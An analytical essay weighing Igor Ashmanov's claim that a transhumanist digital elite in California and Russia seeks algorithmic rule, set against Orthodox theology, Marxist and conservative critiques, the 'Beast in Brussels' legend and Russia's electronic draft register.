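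His case is uneven. He argued that someone whose mind moved to a computer would remember having had a body and so would consider himself a different person. Yet people who lose a leg remember having it and do not conclude that they are someone else. He also held that AI can only recombine existing examples and cannot find causes, which is harder to defend now than it was in early 2025. His warning about vital decisions does not depend on either argument, because intelligence alone does not give a machine the right to make them.

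The difficulty for Ashmanov is that superintelligent machines that governed everybody would govern the executives too. A banker who wants to stay in charge has good reason to fear that future, as Musk apparently did when he wrote about the boot loader. The most extreme transhumanism therefore conflicts with the ambition to rule other people, unless the executive expects the machines to keep obeying him.

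### Conviction or sales talk

Perhaps some executives do not believe what they say. The Spanish philosopher of science Antonio Diéguez takes roughly this view in Catalán's (2025) interview with him, *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*. He says that futurist "charlatanry" hides the economic interests of some people in the technology industry, and advises the public to be neither dazzled nor frightened by it. He considers eternal life pure science fiction, but thinks a longer and improved life is already possible and should be available to everyone, with regulation to protect people's rights. Ashmanov's charge leaves little room for this position, which accepts some enhancement but distrusts the people selling it.

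Altman invested about 180 million dollars of his own money in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to human life. He is probably sincere about wanting people to live longer, since he could have praised longevity without spending anything. But the investment may also make him richer, and it doesn't show how he thinks governments should make decisions.

Some scholars would consider his sincerity irrelevant. Burmistrov (2026), in *Posthumanism and Transhumanism as an Ideology of Digital Capitalism*, places both movements within an economic system. Loskutov (2025), in *Трансгуманизм против гуманизма*, derives transhumanism from "commodity fetishism", Marx's term for treating relations between people as relations between things. He calls transhumanism a utopian and largely irresponsible response to a global crisis. Seravin, in *Технология как идеология*, argues that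 talk of the digital future in general legitimises changes in capitalism.

"Ideology" in the Marxist tradition usually means ideas that make an economic order look natural or inevitable, and they can have this effect whether or not the owners believe them. Ashmanov's charge uses the word for a creed that particular people share. The Marxist version is easier to defend because it needs no evidence about anyone's private beliefs, but for the same reason it cannot show that Altman or Gref holds a low view of humanity. It also implies a different remedy, since replacing the executives with patriotic or religious ones would leave the economic order as it was.

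Other scholars, who have no platform to sell, hold the philosophy or take it seriously. In *Анализ некоторых критических оценок трансгуманизма* (2025), Gubanov and Cheremnykh, who teach at Russian universities, reject the conservative case against transforming human nature. In *Трансгуманизм, наука и лженаука* (2021), Tikhonova calls transhumanism marginal compared with academic philosophy but connects it with attempts to revive the Enlightenment's faith in human reason. People with that much faith in reason are not obviously contemptuous of human beings.

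Torres treats transhumanism as one of seven overlapping movements, along with effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now) and others. Even within the Californian milieu that Torres attacks, there is doubt about how many people hold all of these beliefs. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius, a veteran of the Californian cyberculture, interviews Torres and asks whether a lot of people really buy all of it. It is a good question, because someone can read the same books and repeat the same metaphors without accepting the whole set of beliefs.

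The quotations from the Americans show more than a coincidence of private opinions. Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015, Thiel was an early backer, and all three share a vocabulary, an interest in changing human biology and the money to pursue it. Ashmanov is right that such a circle exists and that some of its members control enormous amounts of other people's data, but the quotations do not show its members agreeing that algorithms should govern.

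The evidence for the charge is much weaker in Russia. Itskov and Medvedev are transhumanists but don't have large databases, and Kovalchuk was attacking transhumanism. Gref runs an institution that has the data, but in his notorious 2012 speech he talked about information and manipulation, not about overcoming death or the limits of the body. To extend the charge from California to Russia, Ashmanov would need a Russian executive who holds the records of millions of people and has argued for transhumanism in his own words.

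## The religious and conservative audiences for the argument

Many religious and conservative Russians object to remaking human beings, whoever attempts it, so they would not need Ashmanov to show them a transhumanist banker with a large database. Some of them were fighting electronic records long before Sberbank had a language model. Knorre and Murashova (2021), in *«В начале было Слово…», а в конце будет число?* ("In the beginning was the Word…", but at the end will there be a number?), trace Orthodox protest against digital technology from the 1990s to the coronavirus pandemic.

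### How Ashmanov addresses different audiences

Ashmanov can interest these audiences without religious language. In July 2026 Накануне.RU, a patriotic news site from Yekaterinburg, published a two-part interview with him. In the headline of the first part, he says the authorities are wrong to try to solve social problems by technical means. In its summary, Накануне.RU adds that personal data leaks on a massive scale and nobody is held responsible. The second part covered website blocking, the VPNs people use to get round it, deepfakes and digitalisation.

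Suppose a school installs facial recognition cameras to stop bullying. The bullies move to the yard behind the gym, and the school now has a database of children's faces that somebody can steal. An Orthodox mother and an atheist father could both object to this, whatever the head teacher thinks about immortality.

Ashmanov's wording varies by occasion. In the 2024 dispute over voice assistants, as a member of an official council, he talked about what a child should hear. At a conference on digitalisation he spoke in terms of addiction and obesity, and with Накануне.RU he complained about bad policy. The subjects differed too, so these three occasions can't show that he tailors his message. But his complaint about policy is noticeably milder about motives, because it implies a mistake that a government can correct, whereas an elite acting on a creed would have no reason to change course.

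### The Orthodox case against transhumanism

The Orthodox case begins with the book of Genesis, where God makes man in his own image. A person's worth comes from that image, so it doesn't depend on health or intelligence. A man with dementia is worth as much as a chess champion, and a faster brain would not make either of them worth more. Transhumanists usually treat present-day human nature as a stage to improve on, so the two sides' disagreement doesn't depend on any particular technology.

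Christians also believe that God took a human body and that the dead will rise with bodies. A copy of someone's mind on a computer would therefore not be the eternal life they hope for, even if it worked perfectly. Christians regard death as an enemy, and the Church does not object to doctors postponing it. But the Church teaches that death came from man's separation from God, and someone who lived to 900 could still be separated from God.

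Valery Zorkin, the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court, defends mortality on secular grounds. He told the St Petersburg International Legal Forum in June 2026 that human imperfection and mortality are not "bugs" but fundamental conditions of freedom, dignity, law and morality, Вести.ru reported. In his view, any attempt to create a "posthuman" with abilities beyond those of ordinary people threatens the constitutional order. A theologian could not fully accept his argument, because Christians believe that the saints in heaven are free even though they are no longer mortal.

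The rest of the Orthodox case is about how people change for the better. Orthodox Christians hope to become like God through grace, God's freely given help, and they respond to it through prayer, repentance and the sacraments. Lagunov (2023), in *Постправда для постчеловечества*, an article in the journal of the St Petersburg Theological Academy, writes that the Christian goes beyond the limits of the created world by grace, while the transhumanist tries to overcome human nature itself. He adds that the improvement transhumanists offer is purely material and does not involve spiritual transformation. For example, a pill that stopped a man from feeling anger would not teach him to forgive.

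Lagunov also sees a close link between transhumanism and technocracy, whose supporters devise schemes in their "mathematical heads" (a phrase from Dostoevsky) that often don't match real life. This supports Ashmanov's pairing of the two only loosely, since most Soviet planners favored such schemes but did not expect immortality.

Lagunov concludes that transhumanism is a quasi-religion with which constructive dialogue is impossible. This seems too sweeping given his own survey of the literature, which found only three Russian dissertations on the subject, two of which treated transhumanism as broadly positive, or at least natural. One connected it with Russian cosmism, whose best-known thinker, Nikolai Fyodorov, was a librarian and devout Orthodox Christian who wanted humanity to use science to raise the dead.

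Archpriest Vladimir Dolgikh comes closer to Ashmanov's complaint about an elite. In *The Anti-Human Essence of Transhumanism*, which OrthoChristian published in January 2023, he goes through the Transhumanist Declaration point by point. He expects the rich to become posthumans because only they can afford the technology, and thinks they will regard those who refuse it as "subhuman". He also argues that a technological mentality treats man as an object of the system.

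The Declaration does not divide people in this way, and it defends individual choice. Dolgikh finds that promise almost mocking, because people who object to digitalisation can already lose rights. This is his best argument, because readers can check whether it is true. His complaint that the Declaration puts humans, animals and artificial intelligence on one level is weaker. The document supports the well-being of all three, but one can care about the well-being of animals without ranking them equally with humans.

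Ashmanov and the theologians agree that nobody should treat a person as an object. The theologians' reason is that people are made in God's image, but Ashmanov doesn't need that reason to object to leaked databases. A thief who buys a pensioner's bank details harms her whether or not she has a soul. Theology also covers cases that Ashmanov's complaint about data does not. A man who pays for his own brain implant and keeps no records on other people may still violate Orthodox teaching, though he isn't part of the digital elite Ashmanov criticizes.

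### What the Church asks of the state

The Church's leaders have treated digital records mainly as a question of freedom. Patriarch Kirill told the State Duma in January 2019 that the Moscow Patriarchate constantly received letters from people worried about electronic replacements for all existing documents, according to Orthodoxia News Agency. He argued that true freedom does not presuppose global control over the human person. In 2013, the Church's bishops had adopted a position asking that people who refuse electronic identifiers be given another way to get services. An unbeliever could support that request, and it would protect people whatever officials think about transhumanism.

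Vladimir Legoida, who speaks for the Church on relations with society and the media, asked in April 2021 for a "balanced approach" to technologies that identify people, Orthodoxia News Agency reported. In OrthoChristian's *There Are Areas Where Artificial Intelligence Should Not Be Allowed*, he rules out AI in the sacraments and confession but does not object to its use for educational videos. He would limit young children's use of AI, but he distrusts alarmist calls for bans and wants thorough research first.

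Some Orthodox scholars worry more than Ashmanov does about how digital technology affects believers. Besschetnova (2026), in *Влияние цифровой трансформации на религиозную жизнь человека*, looks for a "golden mean" that keeps the fundamentals of Christianity without giving up technical progress. She thinks this will be difficult because digital systems rest on an algorithmic kind of thinking that is opposed to religious thinking, and because people may lose their spiritual dimension and inner unity. Better data protection would not resolve her concern, because even a perfectly secure confession app could do this damage.

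The Church has also discussed immortality with technical specialists. In October 2021, its "Faith and Word" festival near Moscow held a panel called "Immortality: Cell and Digit" for 300 delegates and guests, including experts in bioethics and digital technology, Orthodoxia News Agency reported.

### Fadeev's report on dehumanisation

Fadeev combined religious and secular complaints in the report he presented in the Federation Council on 2 July 2026. Its title refers to a "Nuremberg imperative" for an age of "anthropotechnical transition". The report's main claim is that the chief threat is a soft, undeclared dehumanisation that turns people into objects of profiling, correction and management, rather than a fantastical revolt of machines. According to Российская газета, Fadeev commented that the Last Judgement would apparently begin with the quiet fading of humanity.

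A person can accept the report's five red lines, such as the demand that humans write laws and court sentences, without believing in God. Foreign governments also share the one on nuclear weapons, since the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of these weapons.

Fadeev was much less careful about people. He called Kurzweil a lobbyist who works for Google, and he called Harari "simply a charlatan" whose ideas should go before the commission on pseudoscience. Kurzweil published his forecast of a merger with machines seven years before he joined Google, so the job can hardly explain it. Harari had warned in Davos about too much data in too few hands, which is close to Fadeev's complaint.

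According to РАПСИ, Fadeev said in June that digital technology was coming into conflict with some articles of the constitution and that this needed public discussion. In July he gave the example of Article 19, which guarantees equal rights. He argued that elderly people and residents of remote settlements who live outside the digital world lose rights that others keep. Being able to file paper forms at a village post office would help them more than any agreement about human nature.

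In November, according to Вести.ru, he told RT that people could not become appendages of machines because they are incomparably more complex, but also that "we are already manipulated". The second remark weakens the first, since advertisers have always manipulated people with things much simpler than a person, such as billboards.

It is unknown whether Ashmanov contributed to the July report. Российская газета does not name the report's authors or mention him in its account, and his membership in the same council as Fadeev does not establish that he contributed.

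### Yakunin and Bagdasaryan

Two other conservatives help to show what is distinctive about Ashmanov's critique. Vladimir Yakunin, who ran Russian Railways for ten years and now heads a department at Moscow State University, blames an economic order. In BRICS Business Magazine's *Vladimir Yakunin* (2025), he connects dehumanisation with an exhausted neoliberal capitalism that values competition above empathy and altruism. He borrows the term "surveillance capitalism" from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff and describes a "digital panopticon", a prison in which systems collect enough knowledge about people to steer their decisions unnoticed. He opposes letting machines administer justice, healthcare or education.

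Yakunin's remedy is a return to traditional values, including religious ones. But he traces these values to the biological need to survive, which made people unite and protect their young. A priest would find this an odd basis for faith because it makes faith a useful adaptation like the others.

The historian Vardan Bagdasaryan blames a mistaken idea of man. In *Опасная метафора* (2026), published in the nationalist newspaper Zavtra on 3 December, he says that artificial intelligence does not exist and that the term is a metaphor that gives a machine a human quality. He argues that this metaphor leads people to conclude that machines may replace weaker human minds, or that humans should turn themselves into cyborgs. He prefers the term "generative information technologies", and recalls that the Soviet Union preferred "automated information systems".

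Bagdasaryan argues that humans have souls and machines cannot, so a machine's output must differ in principle from the work of human consciousness. That conclusion is doubtful, because a person and a machine can both multiply seven by eight and get 56. He is more convincing when he says that schoolchildren hand over their thinking to machines along with routine work. This could harm them even if the machines' answers were always correct.

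Ashmanov also suspects that somebody promoted the term "artificial intelligence" with far-reaching aims. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 proposal asking a foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College.

Ashmanov knows how such software works, calls it artificial intelligence and wants Russia to compete in it. He also accuses the people with access to the databases, a more specific group than the other two accuse. His charge is therefore easier to test than a complaint about capitalism or the modern idea of man, but readers may also suspect him of alleging a conspiracy.

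### The Beast in Brussels

That suspicion has a long history. In *'Computer-Hitler' Makes a Bid for Power*, an essay for the cryptocurrency site ForkLog, Korolev (2026) traces the "digital concentration camp" back to American Protestants. In 1972 the preacher David Wilkerson used a mock newspaper to promote a film about the end of the world. One article, in the voice of an invented Dr Hendrik Eldeman, described a three-storey computer in Brussels called the Beast. It would give everyone a number for buying and selling, and a laser would etch the number invisibly on their forehead or hand.

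Wilkerson did not hide that the article was fiction, but within months other evangelicals were repeating it as fact. Mary Stewart Relfe included it in a 1981 book, and a Greek monk warned of the Beast in a pamphlet two years later. The story reached Russian Old Believers through underground publications before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 a famous Orthodox monastery published it in a bestseller by Sergei Fomin, a monarchist who believed in a Jewish conspiracy.

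In Russia the legend fed a movement against taxpayer identification numbers. The monk Sergius, whom the Church later defrocked, preached that anyone who consents to having their personal data processed sends all of it to the computer in Brussels. Followers of such ideas feared that the Antichrist would turn people with baptismal names into numbers in an "electronic concentration camp". In 2001 the Church's theological commission concluded that accepting a taxpayer number was not a sin.

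Igor Kuziner, a scholar of religion whom Korolev interviewed, says people have always feared technology, but the fear took on a religious basis in the second half of the twentieth century. He mentions the atomic bomb and, perhaps more important, the growing complexity of machines. Korolev explains that a worker who hated the steam engine could see the steam push the pistons, while most people cannot explain how a computer works.

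This explains Ashmanov's possible listeners better than it explains Ashmanov, who has built software for decades. But the objection is about how listeners use his words. If he doesn't say who belongs to the digital elite, a reader of Fomin will supply his own names. Ashmanov could reduce that risk by naming a company, a database and a decision each time he makes the accusation.

### Documented surveillance

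A fear with religious origins can still be justified, and the Russian state does use electronic registers to restrict people's freedom. A law adopted in April 2023 lets officials serve a draft summons by entering it in an online register, and a man who ignores it may lose the right to leave the country, drive or take out a loan. Novaya Gazeta Europe used the phrase "digital Gulag" to introduce *Why we shouldn’t be surprised by Russia’s ‘digital draft notices’*, a column by the liberal politician Leonid Gozman (2023). Gozman thought the law followed logically from the state's earlier conduct, and he explained it without invoking the Antichrist.

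Academics also study such systems without any talk of prophecy. In *Цифровой паноптикум*, Tomin and Balayan compare how non-democratic states build digital infrastructure to control and suppress society. Korolev grants that the fears may not be entirely groundless, since governments of all kinds are trying to limit cash.

Kuziner doubts the idea of a single worldwide system and thinks the world may be moving towards digital fragmentation. Korolev adds that this could produce many small, mutually hostile camps instead of one big one. Russia's effort to replace foreign models with its own fits that prediction much better than it fits Ashmanov's idea of one elite in Russia and abroad, because a banker in Moscow and an executive in California would be building rival systems.

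The documentary evidence supports what Ashmanov says about the concentration of data, the power it gives and the failure to punish leaks. The objection that he is describing a conspiracy applies to his claim that the people in charge share a transhumanist creed and want algorithms to govern, at least when he infers the creed from the systems they build. His complaint about leaks also counts against the idea of an all-powerful elite, since people with that much control would presumably be able to protect their databases from thieves.
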